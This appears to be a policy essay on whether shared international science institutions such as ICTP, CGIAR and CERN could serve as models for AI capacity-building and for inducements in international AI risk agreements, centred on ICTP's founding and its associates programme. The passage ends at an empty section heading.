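# ICTP, CGIAR and other shared international science institutions as models for AI capacity

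## What a shared science institution is and what a risk bargain asks of it

A shared science institution is a research or training body that several states own, fund or use under common rules. The most famous is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, most of whose members are fairly rich. Since the 1960s, governments and international organisations have set up others specifically to let scientists in developing countries take part in research that their own countries could not support alone.

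These bodies now serve as models in discussions of artificial intelligence (AI). A few countries build the most capable AI systems, and most other states have neither the trained people nor the compute (the processing power needed to train and run such systems) to join them. A shared institution might narrow that gap. It might also give states a reason to sign an agreement limiting dangerous AI development, if membership were open only to signatories.

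Five institutions supply most of the evidence, and they share very different things. The International Centre for Theoretical Physics (ICTP) in Trieste, Italy, pays for scientists who work in developing countries to visit several times over a period of years. According to ICTP's *Associates Programme*, this keeps them in touch with their field and relieves their isolation. CGIAR, a network of agricultural research centres, shares seeds. Eleven of its centres held about 724,000 samples of crops, forage plants and trees in August 2025, by CGIAR's own count, and they make these available under a standard contract.

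The International Centre for Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology (ICGEB) shares training. Its *What we do* lists fellowships, courses and research grants, and laboratories in Trieste, New Delhi and Cape Town. SESAME, in Jordan, shares beam time at a synchrotron, a machine that drives electrons round a ring to produce intense light, which scientists use to examine anything from proteins to Byzantine figurines. They typically visit two or three times a year for a week or two, according to slides hosted by the ICTP. CERN shares particle accelerators, and its *Our Mission* also includes training physicists, engineers and technicians.

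### Capacity in people, organisations and the national system

Shared science institutions are usually said to build scientific capacity, meaning a country's ability to do and use research. Research to Action (2024), summarising a report by Isabel Vogel on strengthening research in developing countries, describes this as the ability to "produce, debate and use" research that fits a country's needs. The Royal Academy for Overseas Sciences begins its definition with the ability to define problems and set priorities. By that definition, a country could publish many papers and still lack an important part of scientific capacity if people elsewhere had chosen all the questions.

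Most writers agree that capacity sits at three levels. OECD's *The Challenge of Capacity Development* (2006), which draws on four decades of aid, calls them the individual, the organisation and the "enabling environment". For science, these are people, organisations and the national system. People hold knowledge, skills and contacts. Organisations, such as universities and laboratories, determine whether those people have time, equipment, colleagues and a salary. The national system is everything the organisations depend on: the science budget, the rules for hiring and promotion, and whether anyone in government wants research.

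A country can gain at one level and not at the next. A physicist from a country with one university might spend two years abroad, learn to do publishable work on new materials, and return to a department that gives her twenty hours of teaching a week, has no journals, and promotes people by seniority. She would have gained a lot and the department almost nothing, and within a few years she would probably have left research or the country. If a donor then bought the journals and paid somebody else to take half her classes, the department would benefit too, but only until the grant ended in its fourth year and the ministry had no research budget to replace it. A report that counted scientists trained would have recorded a success at every stage.

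The OECD attributes failures of this kind mostly to incentives. Rules inside an organisation give or deny people chances to use what they know, and the way a government funds the organisation shapes those rules. Skill is only one input, so the OECD wants evaluators of training to look beyond the trainee to what changed in the organisation she returned to.

The distinction between levels matters in practice because donors have spent heavily on the level of people, with little result at the higher levels. By the OECD's figures, technical co-operation took about a quarter of donor aid in the years before 2006, more than $15 billion a year, and most of it was meant to develop capacity. Yet capacity was one of the targets that responded least to aid, behind infrastructure and child health. The OECD was mainly writing about ministries and public services, so its evidence applies to a physics department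 only by analogy. But a review published by the UK government (2019) found a similar weakness in research itself. Many poorer countries have incomplete research policies and too little money and staff to carry out the ones they have, and their national research bodies are too fragile to respond when demands change.

A shared institution can reach people directly, and it can reach organisations through the people it sends back, perhaps with some equipment or a joint project. The national system is largely beyond its influence. The OECD thinks that donors have very little scope to change a public sector when nobody inside the country is pushing for the change, and the countries it credits with keeping their talent (China, Chile and Botswana among them) had set their own agenda for reform. It also reports that some organisations did well inside a weak system, so a strong national system isn't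 strictly necessary for an organisation to succeed. Still, before looking at any particular case, it is reasonable to expect plenty of visible effect on individuals and much less on countries.

### What an institution can withhold

Whether a government would give anything up to get into an institution depends on whether the institution can keep anyone out. This is a separate question from whether the institution builds capacity.

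Economists distinguish two kinds of shared good, public goods and club goods. With both, one person's use leaves enough for others. Nobody can keep non-payers from using a public good, such as a published theorem, but the provider of a club good can exclude them, as a swimming club does with a gate. The economist James Buchanan developed the theory of club goods in "An Economic Theory of Clubs" (1965). Marciano (2021), in *Retrospectives*, traces it to Buchanan's wish that each member should pay exactly what he wants to pay for a shared service, with no outside authority judging what it is worth to him.

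Buchanan's clubs can also get crowded, which matters for laboratories. If a machine costs 60 million a year, ten members pay 6 million each and twelve pay 5 million. But the machine runs for the same number of hours, so with twelve members each gets less time on it. The members do best to admit newcomers until the saving from one more member equals the loss from extra crowding. The number of members in a club is therefore a decision that existing members have reason to care about. A printed theorem does not raise this problem, because more readers take nothing away from its author.

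The five institutions sit at very different points on this scale. CGIAR is close to the public end. The Crawford Fund (2026), writing about international agricultural research centres in general, describes what they develop as "openly available as international public goods". Some of that openness is a choice. A genebank could physically refuse to post a packet of seed, and it is a rule that makes the packet available. (Once a breeder has the seed and has multiplied it, of course, refusing the next person gets a lot harder.)

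The ICGEB is near the other end. Its fellowships go to nationals of its member states, according to Terra Viva Grants' *International Center for Genetic Engineering and Biotechnology*, an entry in a directory of funders, and each member may submit at most three standard research proposals per funding round. The cap rations grants among members in anticipation of high demand.

CERN and SESAME are harder to place. The Jordan Atomic Energy Commission's *Synchrotron-light for Experimental Science and Applications in the Middle East (SESAME)* quotes SESAME's statutes, which promise free access to scientists of its members and add that the centre is "also open to scientists from the whole world". CERN's 25 member states help pay to build and run the machines and sit in the Council, which takes the important decisions. But over 600 institutes and universities around the world use the facilities,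 according to CERN's *Our Member States*, and funding agencies from non-member states help pay for the experiments they take part in. The United States is an observer there, not a member. Non-members at CERN therefore mostly lack a vote and, to a lesser degree, access to the research.

The ICTP excludes people by a different test. To become an associate, its term for a repeat visitor, a scientist needs a doctorate and a job in a developing country. An older account in the IAEA Bulletin describes a stricter rule, under which the centre appointed associates on condition that they would stay and work in their own country for the length of the award. That is a small bargain, a benefit in return for a promise about conduct, but the centre makes it with individual physicists, who have no weapons programmes to give up.

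An AI institution would offer both sorts of goods. It could not take back a recorded lecture, a published safety method or an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone may download and run) after releasing it. It could withhold hours on a computing cluster, places on a course, or engineers to help a ministry. The institution's two purposes, building capacity and bargaining, therefore conflict. Openness is nearly always better for building capacity, since scientists in excluded countries go without, but it gives away goods that the institution could have used in negotiations.

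### The exchange

Here, a risk agreement is an agreement between states that restricts or supervises dangerous AI development. An inducement is a benefit that the agreement's sponsors offer a state to join or stay. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) studied five security arrangements for technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses, and observed that such agreements often come with benefits for participants. They suggest that an AI agreement could also offer benefits by sharing safe applications of the technology. Their case studies establish that benefits were offered, but it is much harder to prove that any state joined because of them.

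The usual example of a risk bargain is the nuclear one. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, states without nuclear weapons renounce them and accept inspections, and in return they get help with peaceful nuclear energy. One body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), both promotes the peaceful technology and inspects facilities for secret weapons work. The IAEA cannot impose sanctions itself, but if its board decides that a state has broken its commitments, it can refer the matter to the UN Security Council.

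(The IAEA also ran the ICTP until 1996, when it handed the administration to UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, as IAEA's *International Centre of Theoretical Physics (ICTP)* (2010) records. So the idea of putting shared science and arms control under one roof is not a new one.)

It helps to write down what an inducement has to achieve. Let *b* be what the benefit is worth to a state inside the agreement, *b₀* what that state could get of the same thing while staying outside, and *r* what restraint would cost it, after counting whatever it gains from the restraint of others. Then the benefit can tip the decision only if

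*b* − *b₀* > *r*.

For a public good, *b₀* equals *b*, so the left side is zero and the offer persuades nobody, however valuable the good is. This is why it matters who can be shut out. The left side also shrinks when a state can buy or build a substitute on its own, no matter how good the institution would be.

An inducement has to keep a state in the agreement as well as bring it in, and a benefit delivered only once gives it no reason to stay afterwards. A government whose engineers have finished a training course could leave and keep everything they learned. Beam time or compute is better in this respect because a member needs it again the next year. A benefit may also make it easier to do what the agreement is meant to prevent, because the training that lets people run an AI system safely overlaps with the training that lets them build a dangerous one.

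Fellowships go to scientists, but governments decide whether to sign the treaty. If a scientist comes home and the laboratory around her improves, her government has gained something it may be willing to pay for. If she emigrates, it has paid for another country's research staff. The three levels of capacity therefore matter to the bargain, because an institution that helps individuals without strengthening their countries has rather little to offer a foreign ministry beyond prestige, which does have some value.

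The values of *b*, *b₀* and *r* differ enormously between states, in ways that weaken the bargain. A country with no advanced AI industry gives up little by promising restraint and might gain a lot from access to compute and teachers. Wasil and colleagues name the United States and China as the two leading AI powers. Both already have their own researchers and data centres, so a shared institution would add little, and each would give up a great deal by promising restraint. In the nuclear case, the states that had to be persuaded were the ones without the technology. With AI, at least for now, the development that most needs restraining is happening in the states that would fund the institution rather than in those that would send students to it. Smaller states could still matter if they host other people's data centres, or if dangerous systems become cheap enough for many more governments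 to build. It is uncertain how much weight these possibilities deserve.

The first question is whether these institutions built capacity and, if so, at which of the three levels. The second is whether the states whose restraint matters would value a similar institution for AI enough to accept restraint in exchange for it.

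## A centre or more fellowships: the founding of the ICTP, 1960–1964

Before the ICTP was founded, governments argued for three years over whether the IAEA should build a shared institute for physicists from poor countries or pay for more of them to study at existing institutes in rich countries. Both sides agreed that these physicists needed help. De Greiff (2002) reconstructed the dispute in *The tale of two peripheries*, using letters and diplomatic papers from Italian and American archives.

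### Salam's case

The proposal for a centre came from Abdus Salam, a Pakistani physicist and professor at Imperial College London who shared the 1979 Nobel Prize. He presented it to the IAEA's General Conference in Vienna in September 1960, as a member of Pakistan's delegation, and argued for it again in 1962.

Salam began by telling the delegates that theorists had made atomic energy possible, since the idea came from Bohr and Einstein, and Fermi built the first reactor. (He did not mention that Fermi was also a great experimenter.) He argued that the Agency therefore owed theoretical physicists a debt, and that their subject fell within its remit. The delegates accepted at least the history. The resolution they passed, IAEA's *The Establishment of an International Center for Theoretical Physics* (1960), credited theory with "a basic role in the development of atomic energy".

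He also assumed that theory was cheap, because a theoretical institute could interpret data from laboratories like CERN without buying the expensive machines that produced it.

Salam had left Pakistan in 1954 because "sheer intellectual isolation" would have forced him out of physics (quoted in Aguiar, 2015, *A little bit of history*). He thought the IAEA's existing fellowships were ineffective because governments knew nothing about the institutes their applicants would go to. He wanted a single centre, under the United Nations, where physicists could come "as a matter of right at intervals on leave from their countries".

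Of the arguments for a centre, only the need for scientists to have a right to visit favours it over more fellowships. An agency that owed its existence partly to theorists could support them through fellowships instead, and if theory is cheap, so are fellowships in it. But a fellow has to apply, the host may refuse him, and when the award ends he is as isolated as before.

Sigvard Eklund, the Swedish physicist who became the IAEA's Director General in 1961, wrote to several existing institutes to ask whether they would take scientists sponsored by the Agency. CERN replied that it "would hardly be able to contribute". Robert Oppenheimer, at Princeton, said he would be glad to hear of candidates "who might reasonably come here". Opponents of the centre called Princeton's answer encouraging, but Oppenheimer had only offered to consider candidates, and Salam wanted scientists to have the right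 to visit without needing a host's approval each time.

### Penney's case and his sums

The IAEA's Scientific Advisory Committee opposed the centre throughout. Its members included Isidor Rabi, an American Nobel laureate, and Homi Bhabha, who led India's nuclear programme. After the General Conference overrode the committee in 1962, Sir William Penney, scientific adviser to Britain's Atomic Energy Authority, agreed to write out the committee's reasons. He finished in January 1963.

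Penney mainly argued that fellowships at existing institutes, and summer schools in different countries, were "more effective and more economical methods" of reaching Salam's goals.

He supported this by arguing that high-energy theory had "perhaps no immediate practical application" to living standards in poor countries, whereas fluid mechanics, the theory of solids and the use of computers were closer to what people needed. He thought poor countries' research should serve their own needs and grow out of a broad national programme.

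His next premise was that the leading scientists the centre would depend on as visitors would not leave their own institutes for a year or more. A few might come early on out of sympathy, he argued, but the sympathy would fade, the quality would fall, and the centre would end up as a charity with imported theorists. De Greiff calls this argument patronising, and it was, but it was also a testable prediction.

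The last premise was cost, and here Penney gave figures. He counted a $1 million computer as essential.

| | To build and equip | Each year |
|---|---|---|
| Penney's estimate | $2.1–2.25 million | $800,000 |
| Italy's offer | $1 million | $250,000 |
| Left for the IAEA to find | about $1.2 million | $550,000 |
| Share of the IAEA's budget | about 17% | about 8% |

Both percentages imply an Agency budget of roughly $7 million, so the sums are consistent. With its maximum of 80 theorists, the centre would cost $10,000 a year for each, of which the Agency would pay nearly $6,900. Whether $10,000 was a lot depends on what a year's fellowship at Princeton cost, and De Greiff reports no such figure from Penney.

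The computer accounts for most of the gap in the building costs. Without it, the centre would cost between $1.1 million and $1.25 million to build, and Italy had already offered $1 million. The Agency would have had to find $250,000 at most, instead of about $1.2 million. Whether the centre looked affordable therefore depended a great deal on whether theorists needed a computer of their own. (Computing is a far larger part of the bill in AI.)

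### The panel's reply

In February 1963 the IAEA's Board of Governors, chaired by a close collaborator of Salam's, asked for outside advice. Eklund brought three physicists to Vienna in April: Robert Marshak from Rochester, Jaime Tiomno from Rio de Janeiro and Léon Van Hove from CERN. They gave the centre their "most enthusiastic support".

They thought that 20 to 30 hours of computer time a week might be enough, at a cost of about $100,000 at the end of the fifth year. Even if that was a yearly cost, ten years of it would only have matched the price of Penney's computer. They hoped that private foundations would help with the rest. According to *The Birth of the Centre*, a memoir by Hamende, the ICTP's first senior administrator, they also thought that training people for research would matter as much as the research itself. They acknowledged that Copenhagen was the better location for physics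 and that Trieste had more money behind it.

De Greiff points out that the three were not neutral. Marshak had discussed the idea with Salam in 1960, and Tiomno had been Salam's guest in London. But Rabi and Penney came from countries that already had first-rate institutes and would have gained little from another. With eminent physicists on both sides, the governments could cite whichever experts they preferred.

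### The votes

In 1960 member states could support the idea without committing themselves to a centre, because the General Conference was only asking for a study. Nobody voted against it, eleven states abstained, and the United States, the Soviet Union and India all voted in favour. Governments became more reluctant as the centre became a real prospect. When Eklund sent member states a questionnaire in 1962, the American government said it could not yet answer and the Soviet government did not reply.

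The advisory committee had suggested holding one or two summer schools to see whether scientists would come. Salam and his allies held one in Trieste in July and August 1962 and used it to promote the centre. At the General Conference that September, Salam produced a letter from 53 participants who wanted a permanent institute. In IAEA's *An International Centre for Theoretical Physics* (1962), the Director General counted 49 fellows and only four discussion leaders among the 53. Penney's committee later complained that Salam had given a misleading picture of the school. The count supports that complaint, at least if Salam meant the letter to show that leading physicists would keep coming.

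The conference still voted by 57 to none, with four abstentions, to have the Board study "ways and means" of setting up the centre. Developing countries were now the majority and had little money at stake. Rabi wrote to Oppenheimer that delegations "which had no idea what it was all about" had supported the proposal.

India was the exception among them. In June 1963 its embassy in Washington gave the State Department a memorandum arguing that the institute "would not be of benefit to the developing countries", and asked the Americans to oppose it. The memorandum used Penney's arguments. De Greiff attributes the campaign to India's rivalry with Pakistan, which had proposed the centre. India also had the largest scientific community in the developing world, so it probably needed a centre less than most. Almost 15,000 Indian scientists have since come to the centre for extended visits, according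 to *2025*, ICTP's latest annual report.

The Soviet government had opposed Eklund's election. It did not want his agency to have an institute in Western Europe, and it did not want an intermediary in its dealings with the Americans. Britain and France already had strong institutes and preferred to deal with their former colonies directly. None of them wanted to be seen voting against development. The Board approved the centre provisionally in June 1963, and most industrialised countries abstained at the General Conference in September.

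The United States chose to limit the cost instead of blocking the project. American diplomats got the Agency's contribution capped at $55,000, in the form of fellowships, with a total of $110,000 over the first four years. That was a tenth of the yearly sum Penney had expected the Agency to provide.

The cap weakened Penney's argument that the Agency's money might do more good as fellowships. At his own figure of $10,000 each, $55,000 would have paid for five or six theorists. According to Hamende's 1987 article *ICTP in Trieste*, the same $55,000 was joined in Trieste by $278,000 from Italy and $22,000 from UNESCO. Italy had offered its money for a centre in Trieste, and nobody was offering that money for fellowships at Princeton.

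### Why Italy paid

Trieste had been the main port of the Austro-Hungarian Empire. After 1918 it lost its hinterland, and by 1954, when Allied occupation ended, it had high unemployment, no motorway and no civil airport. Paolo Budinich, a physicist at its university, had already tried to make the city the hub of a network of institutes under UNESCO, but tension between East and West ended the plan. In the autumn of 1960 he was visiting a colleague in Rome when a letter arrived from Salam asking for support, and Budinich wrote to offer Trieste.

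A local savings bank put up 100 million lire, about $160,000, for the campaign. The mayor formed a committee to lobby Rome, and in March 1961 the Italian government made a formal offer. The city wanted prestige and spending from the national government. The day after the Board's vote in 1963, Budinich told reporters at the railway station that Trieste now needed an airport, a motorway and a second railway track to Venice.

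Ministers in Rome had other reasons. They hoped to build a nuclear industry, wanted good relations with newly independent states, and saw giving aid as a way to mark Italy as a developed country. Years later, as prime minister, Giulio Andreotti told his foreign minister more bluntly that the law obliged Italy to spend development funds on the Third World anyway, that the recipients knew where this money came from, and that much of it stayed in Trieste. Italy's Mission to the UN still cites the spending, crediting it with making Italy one of UNESCO's five largest contributors in the first quarter of 2025.

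The archives show Salam playing a smaller part in founding the ICTP than in its website's account, which says he established the centre in 1964 in collaboration with Budinich. John McCone, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, suggested a joint East–West institute at a physics conference in August 1960, and Salam turned the idea into a proposal for a theoretical institute under the IAEA. De Greiff finds that by late 1962 only the Italians and Alexandre Sanielevici, a Romanian official at the Agency, were promoting it. In January 1963 Budinich was still urging Salam to visit Trieste and take the directorship, and in February 1964 Salam had yet to accept in writing.

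Salam was still indispensable. He brought the proposal to Vienna, and even Rabi, who opposed it, had "never seen the most skilled professional gather in his votes more effectively". But the votes secured only a small sum from the Agency, and most of the money came through Budinich and his contacts in Trieste and Rome.

### UNESCO and the three-party agreement

UNESCO's first contribution paid for fellowships. In 1970 it became an equal partner in running the centre, although the IAEA continued to administer it for both. The centre's finances stayed precarious because the United States kept it out of the IAEA's regular budget and its future depended on periodic renewals of the agreement with Italy. A $3 million bridge loan from Iran's government got the centre through what an ICTP timeline calls the worst cash shortage in its history.

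The present arrangement, set out in the IAEA's *Text of the Agreement Between the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1996), dates from 1 January 1996. UNESCO now runs the ICTP as a category 1 institute, which is legally part of UNESCO. Italy, the IAEA and UNESCO each have a representative on a steering committee that decides most matters by a two-thirds majority. The committee cannot change a party's contribution without that party's consent. Each party promised to keep its contribution at or above the level agreed in 1990. UNESCO and the IAEA also promised to raise theirs with inflation, provided their governing bodies voted the money. Any party can leave on 24 months' notice.

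Italy supplied 78% of the budget in 1964 and supplies a larger share today. ICTP's *Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* show core contributions of €20.6 million from Italy (about 87%), €2.3 million from the IAEA (about 10%) and €0.7 million from UNESCO (about 3%). Italy added €6 million that year for maintenance, and it lends the buildings free of charge. UNESCO therefore administers an institute for which it pays very little. If Italy gave notice, UNESCO and the IAEA would have two years to replace its share of the core budget.

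The ICTP has no member states, so there is no membership to grant or withdraw. In March 1961, the first expert panel advised that the centre should also be open to states outside the IAEA, and named the People's Republic of China, because it hoped contact between physicists would ease international tension. Under that advice, a government could send its physicists to Trieste without accepting any obligation to the IAEA, so the centre would give it no reason to join the agency.

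### How Penney's predictions turned out

He was wrong that the quality would sink. Oppenheimer wrote in 1965 that the centre had become "one of the leading institutions" in its field within a year, and nine Nobel laureates took part in a conference there in May 2025. Much of the praise comes from people and bodies with ties to the centre or to Salam. Oppenheimer sat on the centre's first scientific council. Paul Matthews, who chaired an admiring review in 1983, had founded the theory group at Imperial College with Salam. UNESCO, which runs the centre, commissioned a favourable evaluation in 2024 that ICTP's *Strategic Plan 2025* summarises. Even allowing for these ties, the centre's physics doesn't look second-rate.

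Penney was closer to the truth about long visits. Hamende's attendance figures imply that visitors from industrialised countries stayed for about ten weeks on average in 1964–65 and about two weeks in 1986. Leading scientists kept coming, but not for a year at a time, and Penney was wrong to assume that the centre needed them to stay that long.

His estimate of the unit cost was very good. The first budget of $355,000 paid for 410 scientist-months, or about $10,400 per scientist-year, and the figure for 1970 is about $9,000. These sums leave out the building and grants from outside bodies such as the Ford Foundation, so the true cost was higher. He overestimated the total for the early years because the centre started small, and he also overestimated the Agency's share.

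The computer turned out not to be essential at the start, but the centre did need access to computing. In 1974 a review committee chaired by Van Hove recommended that the centre make computing readily accessible. Van Hove was one of the three advisers who had thought in 1963 that 20 to 30 hours of computing a week might be enough.

Penney's complaint about practical use is harder to judge, since nobody tried the alternative. But the centre did move towards the subjects he preferred, adding the physics of solids in 1967 and later mathematics, climate, soil physics and microprocessors. It also became more like the summer schools he had recommended. The 1961 panel had wanted "strictly an advanced research institute", but by 1986 research made up only 28% of the time scientists spent there. Of that year's 3,651 visitors, 3,091 took part in courses, workshops and conferences, which lasted about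 three weeks on average.

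## Isolation and brain drain: the ICTP's associates and partner institutes

Unlike visitors who attended courses, the ICTP's associates, who hold jobs in developing countries, had a right to repeated paid visits to Trieste over several years. Salam had asked for this in 1960. Roederer (2001), in *The Constant yet Ever-Changing Abdus Salam International Centre for Theoretical Physics*, dates the scheme to 1964, the year the centre opened.

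Salam hoped the visits would slow brain drain, the lasting emigration of trained scientists from poorer to richer countries. He thought one cause was isolation, meaning that scientists lacked colleagues, literature and equipment at home.

### Salam's causal claim

Salam was drawing on his own experience. He returned to Pakistan in 1951 after working at Cambridge and Princeton, and left again in 1954. In a 1978 *Physics Today* editorial, *Aiding physicists in developing countries*, he recalled that in a country of 90 million (his figure) he could consult only one physicist who had ever worked with Dirac's equations, which describe the electron and are basic to particle theory. The newest issues of the *Physical Review* he could get were from before the Second World War. Annual membership of the American Physical Society cost nearly a month's salary, and the only conference he attended in Britain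 cost him a year's savings.

He claimed that regular visits to a lively institute make a scientist less isolated, and that a less isolated scientist is less likely to emigrate. The ICTP still makes both claims, and writes that the visits help "to eliminate the brain-drain" in associates' home countries.

Isolation and emigration don't always go together, though. A physicist with good colleagues and a good library may still emigrate because the pay is poor or because there is a war on. And an isolated physicist may stay at home and give up physics. In Physics Today's *From Beijing to Kigali, ICTP makes itself at home* (2014), the Sudanese fusion theorist Mohamed Hassan said that without the ICTP he would have abandoned research and gone on teaching in Khartoum, or taken up soap manufacturing like his father. By his own account he was in danger of leaving physics, and he said nothing about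 leaving Sudan. (He went on to be founding director of the World Academy of Sciences, which has its headquarters in Trieste, so a strict count of who stayed at home might even score him as a loss.)

Emigration also makes isolation worse for those who stay. Salam estimated in 1978 that many developing countries had ten or fewer physicists. If three out of ten leave, each of the other seven has six colleagues instead of nine, and a little more reason to follow. This supports the case for the scheme, because keeping one physicist at home may help to keep several. It also suggests that helping one person does little good if the rest of the department is leaving.

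Salam did not think visits were enough. He wrote in the same editorial that real improvement had to come from inside the countries, and that an outside body could only help them towards self-reliance. By then Pakistan had about 100 research physicists for 70 million people. The American Physical Society had nearly 30,000 members in a country three times as populous, or about a hundred times as many per head.

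### The terms of an associateship

Under the ICTP's present rules, a 38-year-old mathematician with a doctorate and a lectureship in Ghana would apply as a regular associate, the category for ages 36 to 45. (Junior associates are 35 or younger.) The award lasts six years and includes three return fares. She must stay at least 30 days to get the fare and may stay no more than 60, so the three trips allow her at most 180 days in Trieste. The centre covers travel and lodging, according to Physics Today's *developing theorists from the developing world*.

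In 1978 Salam said that associates received their fare and "a modest per diem", but no salary. On those terms, an associate needs her own university to give her leave and keep paying her, so the scheme works best for people whose employers already tolerate research.

Scientists aged 46 to 65 with an international reputation can become senior associates. They get a fixed sum for the six years, which they can spend on fares or living costs. They may visit as often as the money allows, again for no more than 60 days at a time.

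Visits under these rules are shorter than they were under the ones Salam and Roederer described. The last column applies to junior and regular associates.

| | 1978 | 2001 | Present rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of award | 5 years | 6 years | 6 years |
| Visits | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Length of each visit | 6–12 weeks | up to 90 days | 30–60 days |
| Most days in Trieste, per year of award | 50 | 45 | 30 |

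An associate can now spend about 8% of the award period in Trieste and spends the rest in the department where she was isolated. The ICTP plans to add longer "sabbatical" visits, which would partly reverse the trend. A separate scheme with the Arab Fund for Economic and Social Development allows up to three visits in three years.

Lack of access to scientific literature has become easier to relieve. Associates anywhere in the world can download digital books from the ICTP's library, which holds more than 50,000, and keep them permanently. This kind of access would have solved Salam's problem with the *Physical Review*, but not his lack of colleagues.

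The average number of new associates each year has barely changed. Physics Today counted 2,500 in the first 50 years, and the ICTP counted more than 3,000 by July 2024, so the average was about 50 a year before 2014 and not much more afterwards. Other counts are harder to reconcile. *Evaluation of the Abdus Salam International Centre for Theoretical Physics (ICTP)* (Perez, Blas and colleagues, 2024), an assessment for UNESCO, counted 366 associates between 2012 and 2023, including visiting doctoral students on another programme. But Physics Today reported 407 active associates in 2014 alone, so at least one of these counts must be incomplete. An evaluation in 2011 had already criticised the centre's records as fragmented and incomplete.

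Two arrangements have extended support beyond the associates to younger scientists. Since 2014 the Simons Foundation, an American charity that supports mathematics and physics, has paid for visits by 71 associates and 60 of their young collaborators. Before that, under a wider federation scheme, institutions in developing countries could send junior scientists to Trieste for up to 150 days if they shared the cost. Senior associates told Perez and colleagues that they had more support for building up their institutions when that scheme was running and there was money to bring students.

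### The diploma

The ICTP's associates have already returned to their home countries or never left. Its postgraduate diploma, a one-year course that began in 1991, takes people at an earlier stage, when they have a first degree and no job to go back to, and prepares them for graduate school.

More than 1,000 students from 85 countries have completed it, according to the ICTP, and over 80% go on to a master's degree or doctorate, many at universities like Harvard and Cambridge. (Physics Today in 2014 gave more than 100 countries for about 600 students. A running total of countries can't fall, so one of these figures is wrong or the definition changed.)

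Freddy Cachazo, a particle theorist from Venezuela, went from the ICTP diploma to a doctorate at Harvard and then to the Perimeter Institute in Canada. He told Physics Today that his teachers in Trieste "were the architects of the path" he followed. His career is a success for him and for physics, but Venezuela lost a physicist, at least for as long as he stays in Canada. The diploma may have led him to leave sooner, though he says he already knew he had to leave.

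The ICTP intends to admit about 40% more diploma students and may extend the diploma to two years. In the same plan, it proposes that its visiting doctoral students enrol at universities in their own countries, to prevent brain drain. This precaution seems sensible, but the diploma has no similar safeguard.

### What the 2024 evaluation measured

Perez and colleagues covered 2012 to 2023. They went to Trieste twice, interviewed staff and partners, held focus groups with students and associates, and analysed the centre's records of 162,549 applications. They also found that the ICTP outperformed most of the institutes they compared it with on citations. The ICTP's own research sections had picked the comparison group, but it included CERN and the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, so they don't seem to have picked weak institutes.

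The evaluators weren't entirely independent of the centre, whose director and heads of research and programmes sat on the group that commented on the draft.

The evaluators gathered evidence on careers through a tracer study, a survey that asks former students where they are now. It was open for two weeks in June 2024, in three languages, and was aimed at the 1,327 people who had been on the centre's long programmes since 2013, excluding associates. The evaluators received 527 answers, a response rate of 40%. That rate is approximate, because the ICTP had no up-to-date list of former students and the survey was also advertised on its website and social media.

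Of the former students with regular jobs, 64% were working in their home countries. Perez and colleagues concluded that the ICTP "is effectively mitigating brain drain".

The 64% excludes respondents who were still studying, almost 80% of whom were abroad. About 65% of the men and 53% of the women had regular jobs, or roughly 60% overall. If everyone else was a student, the share of respondents living in their home countries was about 0.6 × 64% + 0.4 × 20%, or 46%. Some of the students will go home when they finish, so 46% may well underestimate the share who will eventually live there. But it is well below the 64% that the short summary, UNESCO's *Evaluation of the Abdus Salam international Center for Theoretical Physics (ICTP)*, gives as the share of all the former students surveyed who had returned.

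Three in five graduates didn't answer. If the same share of them have regular jobs as of those who did answer, but only 30% of those with jobs went home, then about 44% of all graduates with regular jobs went home. If 80% did, the overall figure is about 74%. It is hard to guess which is closer to the truth. A graduate with a post at a famous university may be keener to answer, while one who went home and left physics may have stopped reading the ICTP's emails.

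The survey is more encouraging about organisations, because most former students in developing countries work at universities and teach, so they probably pass on some of what they learned. When asked what works best for their countries, more respondents chose research collaborations between the ICTP and institutions there (54%) than the return of graduates and scientists (38%).

Before 2024 the ICTP had measured the effect on employment for only one programme, its master's degree in medical physics, which trains about 30 people a year to work in hospitals. It estimated that about 10% of medical physicists working in developing countries had trained there. This estimate is more useful than a satisfaction score (students gave the centre more than 4.5 out of 5) because it relates the training to the size of the profession.

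The evaluators also suggest an indicator that divides the number of ICTP-trained scientists in a country by its number of researchers per million inhabitants. It has a serious flaw, because a worsening brain drain can make the ICTP's impact look greater. A country with 20 ICTP-trained scientists and 100 researchers per million would score 0.2. If half its researchers then emigrated and the 20 stayed, it would score 0.4.

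### What would show that the visits keep people at home

Even a perfect survey of students couldn't show whether the ICTP reduces brain drain, because it couldn't show what they would have done without the ICTP. Suppose a survey finds that, of 100 students, 64 end up at home and 36 abroad. If 50 would otherwise have gone abroad, the ICTP has reduced the number abroad by 14. If only 20 would have gone, it has increased the number by 16.

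The problem is more basic with associates, because they must have a job in a developing country to get the award. A survey of current associates would find nearly all of them there whatever the award did. Knowing where former associates live would be more useful, but they had chosen to work in a developing country before the ICTP paid for anything. The Argentine physicist Diana López Nacir told the ICTP's anniversary meeting in 2024 that the programme "helped me a lot when I returned to Argentina after many years abroad". This is good evidence that it made her return easier, but it doesn't show whether she would have left again without it.

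The evidence for the first step of Salam's claim is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the second. It is easy to believe that visits relieve isolation, since the scientist spends a month or two among colleagues, and associates in the focus groups said that they do. But it is a guess that this keeps scientists at home. Visits could even have the opposite effect, because the people an associate meets in Trieste can offer her a job as well as write papers with her.

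Comparing associates with unsuccessful applicants would come close to settling the question. Selection committees usually rank applicants, and those just above the cutoff differ little from those just below it. The ICTP could follow both groups for ten years and record who still works in a developing country and who still does research. The difference between the groups would be roughly the effect of the award. A lottery among applicants of equal merit would be better still, if the committee would accept one.

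There would be just about enough people for the comparison. With 250 associates and 250 near misses, and about 80% of each group staying in a developing country, chance alone would produce a gap of more than seven percentage points only about one time in twenty. A ten-point gap in favour of the associates would therefore be good evidence that Salam was right, but a three-point gap could easily be chance. At 50 new associates a year, filling the first group would take at least five years of awards, and longer if the centre counted only associates who had been near the selection cutoff.

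An associateship brings prestige as well as contact with other scientists, so to test whether isolation was the reason, the centre would also have to ask both groups about their contacts or count their joint papers with colleagues elsewhere. To see whether departments gain, it could compare those that have an associate with similar ones that don't, and check whether the associate's colleagues publish more or stay longer.

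The ICTP has accepted the evaluators' recommendation to measure its impact on developing countries and has planned a study of the associates with a United Nations University institute in Maastricht. Regular surveys of former students would also help by showing trends. Without a comparison group, though, they would make the 64% figure more precise but would not show what caused it.

### Moving the centre to the scientists

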